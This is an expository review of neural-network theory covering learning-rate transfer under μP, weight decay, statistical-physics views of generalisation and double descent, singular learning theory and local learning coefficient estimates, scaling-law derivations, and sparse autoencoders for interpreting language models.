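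How the learning rate should change with width depends on the version of Muon. Moonshot AI's 2025 variant for large language models multiplies the update by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the width, to make its entries about as large as Adam's. The update's spectral norm then grows as √n, so the learning rate must fall as 1/√n to satisfy the spectral condition. Going from width 256 to 4,096 would divide the rate by 4.

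### Adding layers

Making a network deeper raises a similar problem. Suppose a transformer has L residual blocks and multiplies each block's output by a fixed factor before adding it to the signal. At the start of training, the blocks' outputs are unrelated, so 100 of them add up to about 10 times the size of one, and a factor of 1/√L keeps the total steady as L grows. But during training, the changes in the blocks' outputs can all point in the same direction, and 100 of them can then add up to 100 times the size of one. Each block's change must therefore contribute only about 1/L. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) states this requirement in terms of spectral norms.

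There are two ways to meet it, shown here for 100 blocks:

| Factor on each block | Change inside the block | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√L = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1/L = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The factor 1/√L, proposed in 2023, makes the change inside each block shrink as the network gets deeper. Each block then becomes lazy, meaning it stays close to a linear approximation of itself. Dey and colleagues argued in 2025 that this wastes the block's nonlinearity, and used 1/L instead in a scheme called CompleteP. They reported that training language models with CompleteP took 12–34% less computation than with the best earlier scheme, and that the best learning rate stayed the same as they added layers. The drawback of 1/L is that the blocks contribute very little at first. In a network with 100 blocks, each output is multiplied by 0.01, and if the outputs are unrelated, they add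 up to only about a tenth of one block's output.

The 2026 paper on width and depth applied both kinds of scaling to Muon. CompleteP-style scaling roughly preserved the best learning rate, while 1/√L-style scaling failed to preserve it across depths in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each token's activations.

### Is weight decay doing the work?

Variants of μP are common in practice. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list Cerebras-GPT, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A among the models trained with them. They argue that the usual explanation of why μP works holds only for the first part of training.

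Their argument starts from relative changes. The fraction by which a step changes a layer's output equals the fraction by which it changes the weights, times an alignment ratio. This ratio measures how much better the update lines up with the inputs than the weights do. For random starting weights and a perfectly aligned update, the ratio is √n, so μP makes the relative weight change shrink as 1/√n. In a network 16 times wider, that is a factor of 4. (The learning rate falls by 16 because the starting weights are also 4 times smaller.)

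Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio while training LLaMA-style language models. At first it depended on width, as μP assumes, but it quickly fell to about 1 at every width, after which no correction for width was needed.

They trace this partly to large batches. An update helps each input through that input's own contribution, while the other inputs in the batch add interference. If the contributions are unrelated, the interference is about √(B/n) times as large as the input's own contribution, where B is the number of inputs in the batch and n is the network's width. Their batches had 1,048,576 tokens, so at a width of 2,048 the interference would be about 23 times as large. μP's theory keeps the batch size fixed as the width goes to infinity, and in that limit the interference disappears.

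Weight decay then determines the size of the updates. In the common version of AdamW, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight decay setting. The weights grow or shrink until the decay balances the growth caused by the updates, and the relative size of an update is then proportional to √(ηλ). When μP lowers η, engineers can either leave λ alone (standard scaling) or raise it so that ηλ stays the same (independent scaling):

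| Model | η | λ | ηλ | Relative updates later in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base width | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 16 times wider, standard | 0.00025 | 0.1 | 0.000025 | ¼ |
| 16 times wider, independent | 0.00025 | 1.6 | 0.0004 | 1 |

Standard scaling keeps the reduction that μP prescribes, while independent scaling eventually cancels it. If μP's assumptions held throughout training, standard scaling should transfer better. Kosson and colleagues found that independent scaling transferred better in models with up to a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, and several earlier studies also found that transfer requires it.

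On this account, μP works mainly as an extra warm-up, which makes early updates smaller and then fades. To test this, Kosson and colleagues replaced μP's scaling with an exponential increase in the learning rate at the start of training. In some set-ups the best rate then transferred about as well as with μP, although training was less stable at high rates. Lengthening the usual linear warm-up helped less. The result for standard scaling is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, but the warm-up experiment is less decisive because the exponential warm-up sometimes needed tuning.

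Independent scaling can also be justified under μP's assumptions. *GQA-μP* (2026) derives the same rule from the spectral condition. If the weights and the updates both keep a constant spectral norm as the network grows, the decay term ηλW stays in proportion to them only when ηλ is constant. The success of independent scaling is therefore consistent with both explanations, but the measured alignment ratios can distinguish between them.

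Researchers can also use measured alignment to correct the rule. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that keep their weights and activations at a fixed length, and finds an alignment halfway between none and full. The hidden-layer learning rate should then fall with width n as n^(−3/4). For a network 16 times wider, the rate of 0.004 becomes 0.0005, compared with 0.00025 for full alignment and 0.001 for none.

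Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, reply that weight decay is not essential to hyperparameter transfer. They trained GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048 and tried all 16 combinations of the four differences between μP and a standard set-up. Most of μP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embeddings. Their standard set-up divides every learning rate by the width, so the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly at width 2,048 than at width 128. Restoring the embeddings' learning rate made the standard set-up transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the standard set-up's instability. The most stable set-ups transferred well without weight decay, and adding weight decay alone was not enough to fix the unstable ones.

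The two studies compare μP with different alternatives, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. Kosson and colleagues examine what happens if the hidden matrices keep their full learning rate as the network gets wider. Kalra and Barkeshli divide that rate by the width in every run, so they do not test whether the division is needed. The studies do conflict over weight decay, although Kosson and colleagues found partial transfer without it. They attribute this to the fact that weights without decay keep growing in proportion to the learning rate, which removes most of the rate's effect on relative updates.

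Kalra and Barkeshli's results suggest caution, partly because they used only one random seed per setting. Transfer became much more fragile when they changed the attention scaling, but their heads had 64 dimensions at every width, so the change only meant dividing all the attention scores by 64 instead of 8. A theory of width doesn't explain why this constant factor should matter for transfer.

In a more realistic schedule, the number of training tokens grows with the number of weights. At fixed depth and batch size, a network 16 times wider trains for about 256 times as many steps, whereas μP assumes that the number of steps stays fixed. In experiments with this schedule, more weight decay made the loss of wide models more sensitive to errors in the learning rate. Making the product of learning rate and weight decay, ηλ, fall as 1/n², where n is the width, reduced how much the best learning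 rate shifted with width. However, the loss still responded differently to the learning rate at each width, and the right scaling for weight decay in such runs is unknown.

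## What does statistical physics say about how networks generalise?

The rules for starting weights and learning rates help a network fit its training data, but they don't predict how well it will do on new examples. A large network can usually fit the same data in many ways, and some of those fits fail badly on new examples. To study this, statistical physicists treat every possible setting of the weights as a state of a physical system and ask which states are typical.

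### Loss as energy

At temperature T, a physical system is in a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). If the loss L takes the place of the energy, a weight setting w has probability proportional to exp(−L(w)/T). Any one setting with a low loss is more probable than any one with a high loss, but there may be so many more settings with a slightly higher loss that their combined probability is greater.

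Suppose one valley of the loss surface has a loss of 0.10, and another has a loss of 0.11 but contains 1,000 times as many weight settings. The more probable valley is the one with the lower free energy, L − T log(volume), where L is the loss and T is the temperature. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the wider valley is more probable when 6.9T exceeds 0.01, or when T is above about 0.0014, and the deeper valley is more probable below that temperature.

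The full translation, much of which appears in the dictionary that Huang and Deng compile, goes as follows:

| Physics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Energy | Loss |
| Microscopic state, such as the direction of every magnet | One setting of all the weights |
| Temperature | Noise in the gradient steps |
| Entropy | Logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given loss |
| Impurities frozen into a material | The training examples |

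Spin-glass theory became useful for studying networks because training examples play the same role as the impurities in a spin glass. The impurities are random but stay fixed while the magnets move, just as the training examples stay fixed while the weights change.

### The replica method

To predict the result for a typical dataset, physicists need the average of log Z over datasets, where Z is the volume of weight settings that fit the data. The average of Z is easier to calculate but can be misleading. If nine datasets in ten leave a volume of 1 and the tenth leaves a volume of 1,000,000, the average is about 100,000, far from the typical volume of 1.

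The replica method rewrites log Z as the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n approaches zero. For Z = 100 and n = 0.01, the formula gives 4.71, and the true logarithm is 4.61. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ describes n copies of the network, called replicas, that all train on the same data. Averaging over the data removes it from the calculation but makes the copies depend on one another. For large networks, the result depends only on how similar each pair of copies is, and the simplest version of the method assumes that all pairs are equally similar. The physicist then takes the formula derived for whole numbers and lets n approach zero.

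This last step is not guaranteed to be valid, and the assumption of equal similarity is sometimes wrong. The method still produced results about learning that rigorous mathematics could not at the time, according to *Neural networks*, a review by Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), and mathematicians have since proved some of them.

### How much can a perceptron store?

Elizabeth Gardner used the method on the perceptron, a single unit that outputs 1 or −1 depending on the sign of a weighted sum of its N inputs. She gave it P random patterns with random labels and calculated the volume of weight settings that get every label right. The volume shrinks with each pattern and typically reaches zero at P = 2N.

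The same number appears in a case small enough to draw, with two inputs and four points in the plane, no two of them in line with the origin. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, each point's label flips twice, giving 8 of the 16 possible labellings. At P = 2N, the perceptron can produce exactly half of all labellings. For large N, this fraction drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none around P = 2N, which physicists call a phase transition.

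If every weight must be 1 or −1, the capacity falls to about 0.83N. Simple counting gives a limit of N, because there are 2^N weight settings and each random pattern rules out half of them on average. This overestimates the capacity because a few datasets with unusually many solutions raise the average, a problem the replica method was meant to avoid.

Every unit in a Hopfield network is a perceptron, so Gardner's result also implies that a network of N units with the best possible connections could store about 2N random patterns, more than ten times as many as with Hopfield's rule.

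### Learning from a teacher

Random labels contain nothing to generalise, so physicists study generalisation with a teacher–student set-up. A teacher network with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a student network learns from the labelled examples. If both are perceptrons and the inputs are evenly spread in all directions, the share of new inputs on which they disagree is the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°. An untrained student is at about 90° to the teacher and gets about half the answers wrong. If training reduces the angle to 18°, the student gets a tenth wrong.

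The replica method predicts this angle from the ratio of examples to weights. Classical learning theory mostly gives bounds that hold even for the worst data, and these tend to be far too pessimistic for large networks. The physics calculation gives the actual error on typical data, but the result depends on an assumption about what typical data look like.

Gabrié and colleagues describe extensions to simple two-layer networks, but call deeper networks with layers of comparable widths a major challenge. A more awkward problem is that, for simple networks that classify random patterns, efficient training algorithms don't find the most common solutions. They end up in rarer regions where many solutions lie close together. A correct calculation of the typical solution can therefore describe a network that training would never produce.

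### Double descent

Textbooks used to teach that test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues pointed out that the error often falls again if the model keeps growing, and called this shape double descent. Linear regression shows where the peak between the two descents comes from.

Take n = 100 training examples, each with p random inputs of variance 1, and fit one weight per input. The labels contain noise of variance 1. The fitted weights pick up some of this noise, which adds the following to the squared error on new examples:

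p/(n − p) if p is below n

n/(p − n) if p is above n

Statisticians call this the variance part of the error. The formulas hold for large n and p, and the exact averages near the peak are slightly higher.

| Parameters | Smallest singular value of the data, roughly | Variance part of the test error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.9 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 1 |

The middle column comes from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which puts the smallest singular value of the 100-by-p data matrix near the difference between √100 and √p. To fit the labels, regression divides the noise in each singular direction by that direction's singular value, so a value of 0.5 doubles the noise and a value of 4.1 reduces it to about a quarter. At 100 parameters the smallest singular value is close to zero and the formula goes to infinity. Beyond 100, infinitely many weight settings fit the data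 perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which becomes less sensitive to noise as parameters are added.

The peak occurs at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example. Adding data can move a model closer to this threshold. For a model with 110 parameters, going from 50 examples to 100 raises the variance part of the error from 0.8 to 10.

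The model with 200 parameters is still worse than the one with 50 if 50 inputs are enough to describe the target. With 200 parameters, 100 examples cover only half the directions in which the true weight vector could point, so the fit misses about half of its squared length. In the second descent, test error falls below its first minimum when the extra parameters help to represent the target, as they often do in neural networks.

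Regularisation shrinks the peak. Ridge regression penalises large weights with strength a, which changes the factor multiplying the noise from 1/s to s/(s² + a) for a singular value s. With a = 10, the factor falls from 2 to 0.05 for s = 0.5, but only from 0.053 to 0.051 for s = 19. The penalty also suppresses any real signal in the weak directions, but near the threshold the reduction in noise outweighs this loss, and a well-chosen penalty can remove the peak entirely. Early stopping has a similar effect because gradient descent fits the weak directions last.

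In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak in real networks, including ResNets, plain convolutional networks and translation transformers, as they grew past the size needed to fit their training sets. It was clearest when some training labels were deliberately wrong. Large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only about once and never fit it exactly, so there is little reason to expect the peak in ordinary pretraining.

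Huang and Deng describe the interpolation threshold as a phase transition, and Gabrié and colleagues recount a comparison with jamming, the point at which loose grains pack into a rigid solid. The calculation above for linear regression doesn't depend on either comparison. Researchers can use the comparisons to decide where to look for a peak in a deep network, but not to predict its height.

### Does training have a temperature?

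For stochastic gradient descent, the temperature is supposed to come from the random choice of batches. Take the loss ½hw² with curvature h, and let the gradient from one example have noise of variance C. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the variance to C/B. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²C/B. When the two effects balance, and ηh is small, the average of w² is

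ηC/(2Bh)

A particle in the same bowl at temperature T has an average w² of T/h. The two match if

T = ηC/(2B)

So doubling the learning rate and the batch size together should leave the temperature, and roughly the outcome, unchanged. Priya Goyal and colleagues tested this kind of scaling in 2017 by training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 images instead of 256 and a learning rate 32 times higher. After a gradual warm-up, the network reached the same accuracy as with the smaller batches. With much larger batches, the accuracy fell. The result fits the thermal picture, but it can also be explained without noise, because one long step moves the weights about as far as 32 short ones.

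A single temperature also requires C to be the same in every direction, and it isn't. Huang and Deng note that the noise tends to be larger where the loss is more curved. If η = 0.001 and B = 10, a direction with h = 100 and C = 100 has a temperature of 0.005, while one with h = 1 and C = 1 has a temperature of 0.00005. The average w² is then the same in both directions. In true equilibrium the weights would spread ten times farther along the flat direction than along the steep one, so no value of T makes exp(−L/T) describe their actual distribution.

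If the noisiest directions are also tilted relative to the valley's axes, the weights keep circulating around the minimum on average, even after their distribution has stopped changing. This never happens in a system at equilibrium. Most training runs also stop long before the distribution settles. Calling η/B a "temperature" is therefore reasonable only in the sense that it controls how noisy training is, and the formulas of equilibrium thermodynamics do not carry over.

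### Counting the good weights: singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from Bayesian statistics, where the equilibrium distribution holds by definition. A Bayesian learner keeps every setting of the network's weights and gives more probability to those that better explain the n training examples, so 1/n acts as the temperature. Settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best remain plausible, so generalisation depends on how fast their volume shrinks as n grows.

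For one weight with the loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, a range proportional to ε^(1/2). For the loss w⁴, the range is proportional to ε^(1/4). If the tolerance ε becomes 16 times smaller, the range becomes 4 times smaller for w² and only 2 times smaller for w⁴. The exponent is the learning coefficient λ, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. (The same letter stood for eigenvalues in earlier sections.)

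When each of d weights adds its own quadratic term to the loss, λ is d/2. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The loss (u + v)² has two weights but λ = 1/2, because raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. Networks have many such redundancies, and models with them are called singular. The Hessian doesn't fully determine λ, because w⁴ and a completely flat direction both have zero curvature at the minimum but contribute different amounts to λ.

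Near a minimum with loss L, the plausible volume is about n^(−λ), so the free energy, on the scale where it grows with n, is roughly

F = nL + λ log n

Adding one example increases F by the learner's expected loss on that example, which is about L + λ/n. Generalisation therefore depends directly on λ. If λ is 1,000 and there are 100,000 examples, the learner's expected loss is about 0.01 above L, its best possible loss.

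The formula also predicts sudden changes in the solution a network learns. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.20 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.19 and λ = 50. The first has the lower free energy up to about 43,000 examples, and the second has the lower free energy after that. The learner moves from a crude solution to a more complicated one once it has enough data to justify the extra complexity.

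These statements describe how Bayesian learners behave as they get more data, so they do not describe how gradient descent behaves as it takes more steps. They also do not explain why the functions with small λ should be the right ones for photographs or text.

### Measuring the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ for a realistic network, so *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) proposes estimating it around one trained setting w*. In thermal terms, a particle at a low temperature T has an average energy of T/2 in the bowl w² and T/4 in the bowl w⁴. Dividing the average energy by T gives λ in both cases.

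The estimator runs a noisy version of gradient descent from w*. Each step combines a gradient from a small batch, a pull back towards w* and random noise. The estimate is the average rise in loss above its value at w*, divided by the temperature. Lau and colleagues set the temperature to (log n)/n. With 50,000 examples this is about 0.0002, so an average rise of 0.05 would give an estimate of about 230.

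They tested their estimation method on deep linear networks, the only deep networks for which exact values are known, and the estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 has no known true value to compare with, but higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimate and better test accuracy. This fits the thermal picture, in which noisier training should favour roomier regions.

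The sampling used to estimate the local learning coefficient can easily go wrong. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that using small batches removes the guarantee of an unbiased estimate, although the results agreed with a slower standard method in its tests. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several samplers on deep linear networks and found that some systematically overestimate the coefficient. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), some estimates were negative, which the true coefficient cannot be, because the sampler had moved to a different and better solution. Researchers choose the sampler's settings partly by eye. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), for instance, describes looking for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays flat.

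### Stages of training in small language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate while training a two-layer language model with 3 million weights. The estimate rose and fell, with brief plateaus in between. They used the plateaus to divide training into five stages, then looked for matching changes in the model.

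| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The test loss alone shows little sign of these boundaries. Hessian statistics did not show clear boundaries either in a second transformer, which was trained on small regression problems.

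This evidence is suggestive, but the test is lenient because something is always changing in a network early in training, and Hoogland and colleagues searched for matching changes after they had drawn the boundaries between stages. They present the two models as case studies and say that a causal link has yet to be established. The estimate also fell during the third stage, while the previous-token heads were forming, whereas the learner in the example above moves to a solution with a larger λ. The free energy formula allows moves to a smaller λ, but no theory yet explains their timing.

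### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrowed another idea from magnetism. A magnet's susceptibility is how strongly it responds to a weak external field, and physicists can work it out from the magnet's random fluctuations without ever switching the field on. For a network, the "field" is a small change in the training data, such as a little more legal text, and the response is how the loss around one attention head changes. The susceptibility is

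χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights move, ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old, and Cov is their covariance over the sampled weights. Nobody has to retrain anything. The calculation also works for a single token. After subtracting each head's average, a negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value that it works against it.

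Baker and colleagues calculated these values for all 16 heads of a 3-million-weight model, on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, and looked for the main patterns. The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second largest separated the heads of the induction circuit, which earlier work had identified by other means, from all the rest. It did so in four separately trained models, but accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the method to the 14-million-weight version of Pythia and found that 780,000 susceptibility measurements fell into readable clusters, such as sentence starters and the ends of sentences.

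### Do the estimates measure anything new?

Researchers have since applied these methods to a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and a reward model with 9 billion, but no independently known circuit existed at that size to check them against. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) supplied a circuit for comparison by using interventions to identify the parts of Pythia-1B that match closing brackets to opening ones. They then compared this circuit with the geometry of all 144 heads and MLPs at 154 points in training.

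Their most damaging result is that the sampler, with standard settings, moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, which changed the model's predictions. The resulting estimate describes a large region that includes quite different models, not just the neighbourhood of the trained one. When they strengthened the pull towards w* enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the pull and carried no information about the loss.

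Ji and colleagues therefore drew small random changes they knew were safe. Within that region the loss was almost perfectly quadratic. At one typical setting, everything beyond the curvature changed the estimate by 0.03%. The w⁴ directions that distinguish singular learning theory from ordinary curvature made almost no difference there. The estimate also kept growing as they lowered the temperature, because the curvatures run continuously from large to small with no gap at which to stop counting. In practice, the estimate depends on the temperature, and nobody has shown that it settles at one true λ.

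The geometry was still somewhat related to function. At the end of training, the estimates for the 144 parts had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the damage done by deleting each part. On brackets in natural text the correlation was 0.16, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on such text. During training, changes in a part's average curvature correlated with changes in its importance, with a median of 0.51, but most of this was a trend shared by the whole model. Two simpler measures were more specific to each part: how sensitive the predictions are to scaling its output, and how many of its directions are steeply curved.

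The local learning coefficient has a sound mathematical basis, and estimating it can help identify moments in training worth examining. But there is little evidence that it detects anything in large models that curvature would miss.

### Can theory predict scaling laws?

The loss of a large model usually falls roughly as a power law as the training data grows. The part of the loss above some floor is proportional to P^(−α), where P is the number of training tokens. If α is 0.185, ten times as much data cuts that part by 35%.

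Deriving a power law is easy. Suppose that a task needs many separate skills, that the k-th most common skill has frequency proportional to 1/k², and that a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned m skills, the frequencies of the rest add up to about 1/m, which is a power law. If the frequencies are proportional to 1/k^1.5 instead, the total falls as 1/√m. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a theory of this kind in 2023. Other theories derive power laws from the spectrum of a fixed kernel, from the number of dimensions along which the data vary, or from the way networks pack many features into few dimensions. Because so many mechanisms produce a power law, observing one is not evidence for any particular mechanism. A correctly predicted exponent would be evidence, but most of these theories depend on a quantity, such as the frequency of skills, that nobody can measure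 beforehand.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, get an exponent from two measurable properties of text. The correlation between tokens n places apart fades as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ). Their argument has three steps:

1. Random error in a correlation measured from P tokens is about 1/√P, so a model can only learn from correlations stronger than that.
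2. Correlations at distance n are stronger than the error up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)), which sets how far back the model can usefully look.
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining loss is the uncertainty at that distance, which falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured values are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. Ten times as much text should let a model use context from 3.7 times farther back, and the predicted exponent is 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, β = 0.94 and γ = 0.265 give 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the loss of GPT-2-style models trained from scratch, within error margins of 0.013 and 0.025. When the loss curves for different context lengths were rescaled as the theory prescribes, they largely fell on a single curve, as predicted.

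This is the best attempt so far, because nobody fitted the exponent to the scaling curve. However, the prediction still depends partly on trained models. Counting pairs of tokens in the text gives β, but there are far too many long sequences to count for γ, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the models they had trained on the most text. Several other architectures, including Mamba, gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. On Wikipedia the correlations follow two different power laws, and the prediction uses only the one for distances up to about 32 tokens.

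The theory does not cover model size or computing power. Its third step also fails for shallow networks and fixed kernels, which learn too slowly within the range of context they can use. In the experiments, that range was a few tens of tokens. Frontier models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more, and nobody has tested whether the same two exponents govern the loss at that scale.

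## Can sparse coding separate the features inside a network?

Some theories of scaling laws assume that networks represent more features than their layers have dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A language model with layers 4,096 units wide probably represents far more than 4,096 features, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated ones, which makes the unit hard to interpret. Neuroscientists and engineers have dealt with similar mixtures, and they can often separate the components if only a few are active at a time.

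### Few active components, few measurements

Sparse coding describes each signal as a sum of a few components from a large collection called a dictionary. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs from as few components as possible. Most of the components they found were short edges with a particular position and angle, like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

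Compressed sensing, which Emmanuel Candès, David Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, applies when the dictionary is known but there are fewer measurements than components. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which red, green and blue are three directions in a plane, 120° apart. The three directions sum to zero, so a dark red with the amounts (⅓, 0, 0) has the same point as a salmon pink with (1, ⅔, ⅔). If each colour may mix at most two of the three, each point corresponds to only one colour, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white.

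*Complete or Sparse* (2026) states the general condition. If at most k components are active, the measurements determine them when no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels out. Otherwise, two different sets of k components could produce the same measurements. (The colours can break this rule because their amounts are never negative.)

Even if only one set of active features fits the data, there are too many sets to try them all. If 50 of 100,000 possible features are active, there are about 10¹⁸⁵ sets of 50. Basis pursuit instead finds the solution whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values, which a computer can do efficiently. This solution is the right one if the features' directions overlap little enough. Random directions usually do when the number of dimensions is a modest multiple of k ln(n/k), where k is the number of active features and n is the number of possible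 features. Here k ln(n/k) is 50 × ln 2,000, or about 380, so a few hundred to a few thousand dimensions can be enough for 100,000 features.

### What can a single layer read back?

A network layer doesn't run basis pursuit, and *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that the guarantee alone doesn't provide a practical decoder. The simplest way to read a feature is to take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction. This gives the feature's strength plus interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that direction.

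Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with either sign. The interference from 50 active features of strength 1 therefore mostly cancels, leaving about √50 × 0.016 = 0.11. Subtracting 0.5 and applying a ReLU removes nearly all of it. But if all 50 overlap with an inactive feature with the same sign, the interference reaches 0.78 and the feature looks active.

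Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved results for both situations, for features that are either on or off. Up to constant factors, they compare with basis pursuit as follows:

| Method | Which sets of active features it recovers | Width needed | Width for 50 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | All | k ln(n/k) | 380 |
| Dot products, bias and ReLU | Nearly all random sets | k ln n | 580 |
| The same, with ideally spaced directions | All | k² | 2,500 |

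One ordinary layer can do almost as well as basis pursuit if features become active independently. In real text they often don't, since a passage that mentions sonnets is likely to mention rhyme too.

### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training finds such an arrangement. Superposition is their name for storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Their network compresses a list of feature strengths, a, and tries to restore it:

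h = Wa

â = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and multiplying a vector by Wᵀ gives its dot product with each of these directions. In the training data, each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss was the sum of the features' squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks of this kind never stored more features than they had dimensions.

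The opposite pairs show why sparsity matters. Suppose two features have weights 1 and −1 in a single dimension. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0, h is 0.8 and the outputs are correct, at 0.8 and 0. If their strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and both outputs are wrong. When each feature is independently active 10% of the time, sharing the dimension causes errors 1% of the time, while dropping one feature causes errors 10% of the time. As the features become sparser, the best arrangement switches abruptly from dropping a feature to sharing a dimension, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change.

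They also say that how much of this applies to real networks is very unclear. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a unit can respond to several features even when no directions overlap, because the features may be rotated away from the units. Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more specific evidence. They predicted that the loss from interference should fall as 1/width, because the squared overlaps between random directions average 1/width. In open language models they measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted 1. But they treated each token as a feature and examined only the output matrix, so the result is only weak evidence about the layers in between.

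### Training and reading a sparse autoencoder

In compressed sensing the dictionary is known, but nobody knows the feature directions in a trained network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to learn them from the activations h:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The numbers in z are called latents, and there are usually many more of them than activations. Each column of D is the direction for one latent. Training minimises the average of

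|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second keeps most latents at zero. The columns of D usually have a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could lower the second term by shrinking z and enlarging D.

The penalty also makes active latents too small. For a single feature of strength 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the latent is 0.9. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents, a design called TopK.

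In a typical case, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model whose layers are 2,304 units wide. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one GPU. Between 80 and 320 latents were active per token.

To interpret a latent, researchers collected the passages that activated it most and had a language model write a short description of them, such as "math expressions". A second language model used the description to guess which of 100 other passages activated the latent. This model's accuracy is the latent's interpretability score. A high score shows that the description fits the latent, but the test doesn't measure whether the network uses it.

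### From 512 units to GPT-4

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used an SAE to split the 512 MLP units of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Amplifying one latent made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. According to Shi and colleagues, training the Gemma 2 SAEs took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. This work showed that SAEs could be trained on large models and find latents with readable descriptions, but it did not show that those latents were the features the models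 used.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to a third unexplained. Part of this gap closes as SAEs get larger. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. Extrapolating the fit suggests that about 19% would remain however large the SAE became. A linear function of the activations can predict some of the remainder, so it isn't pure noise.

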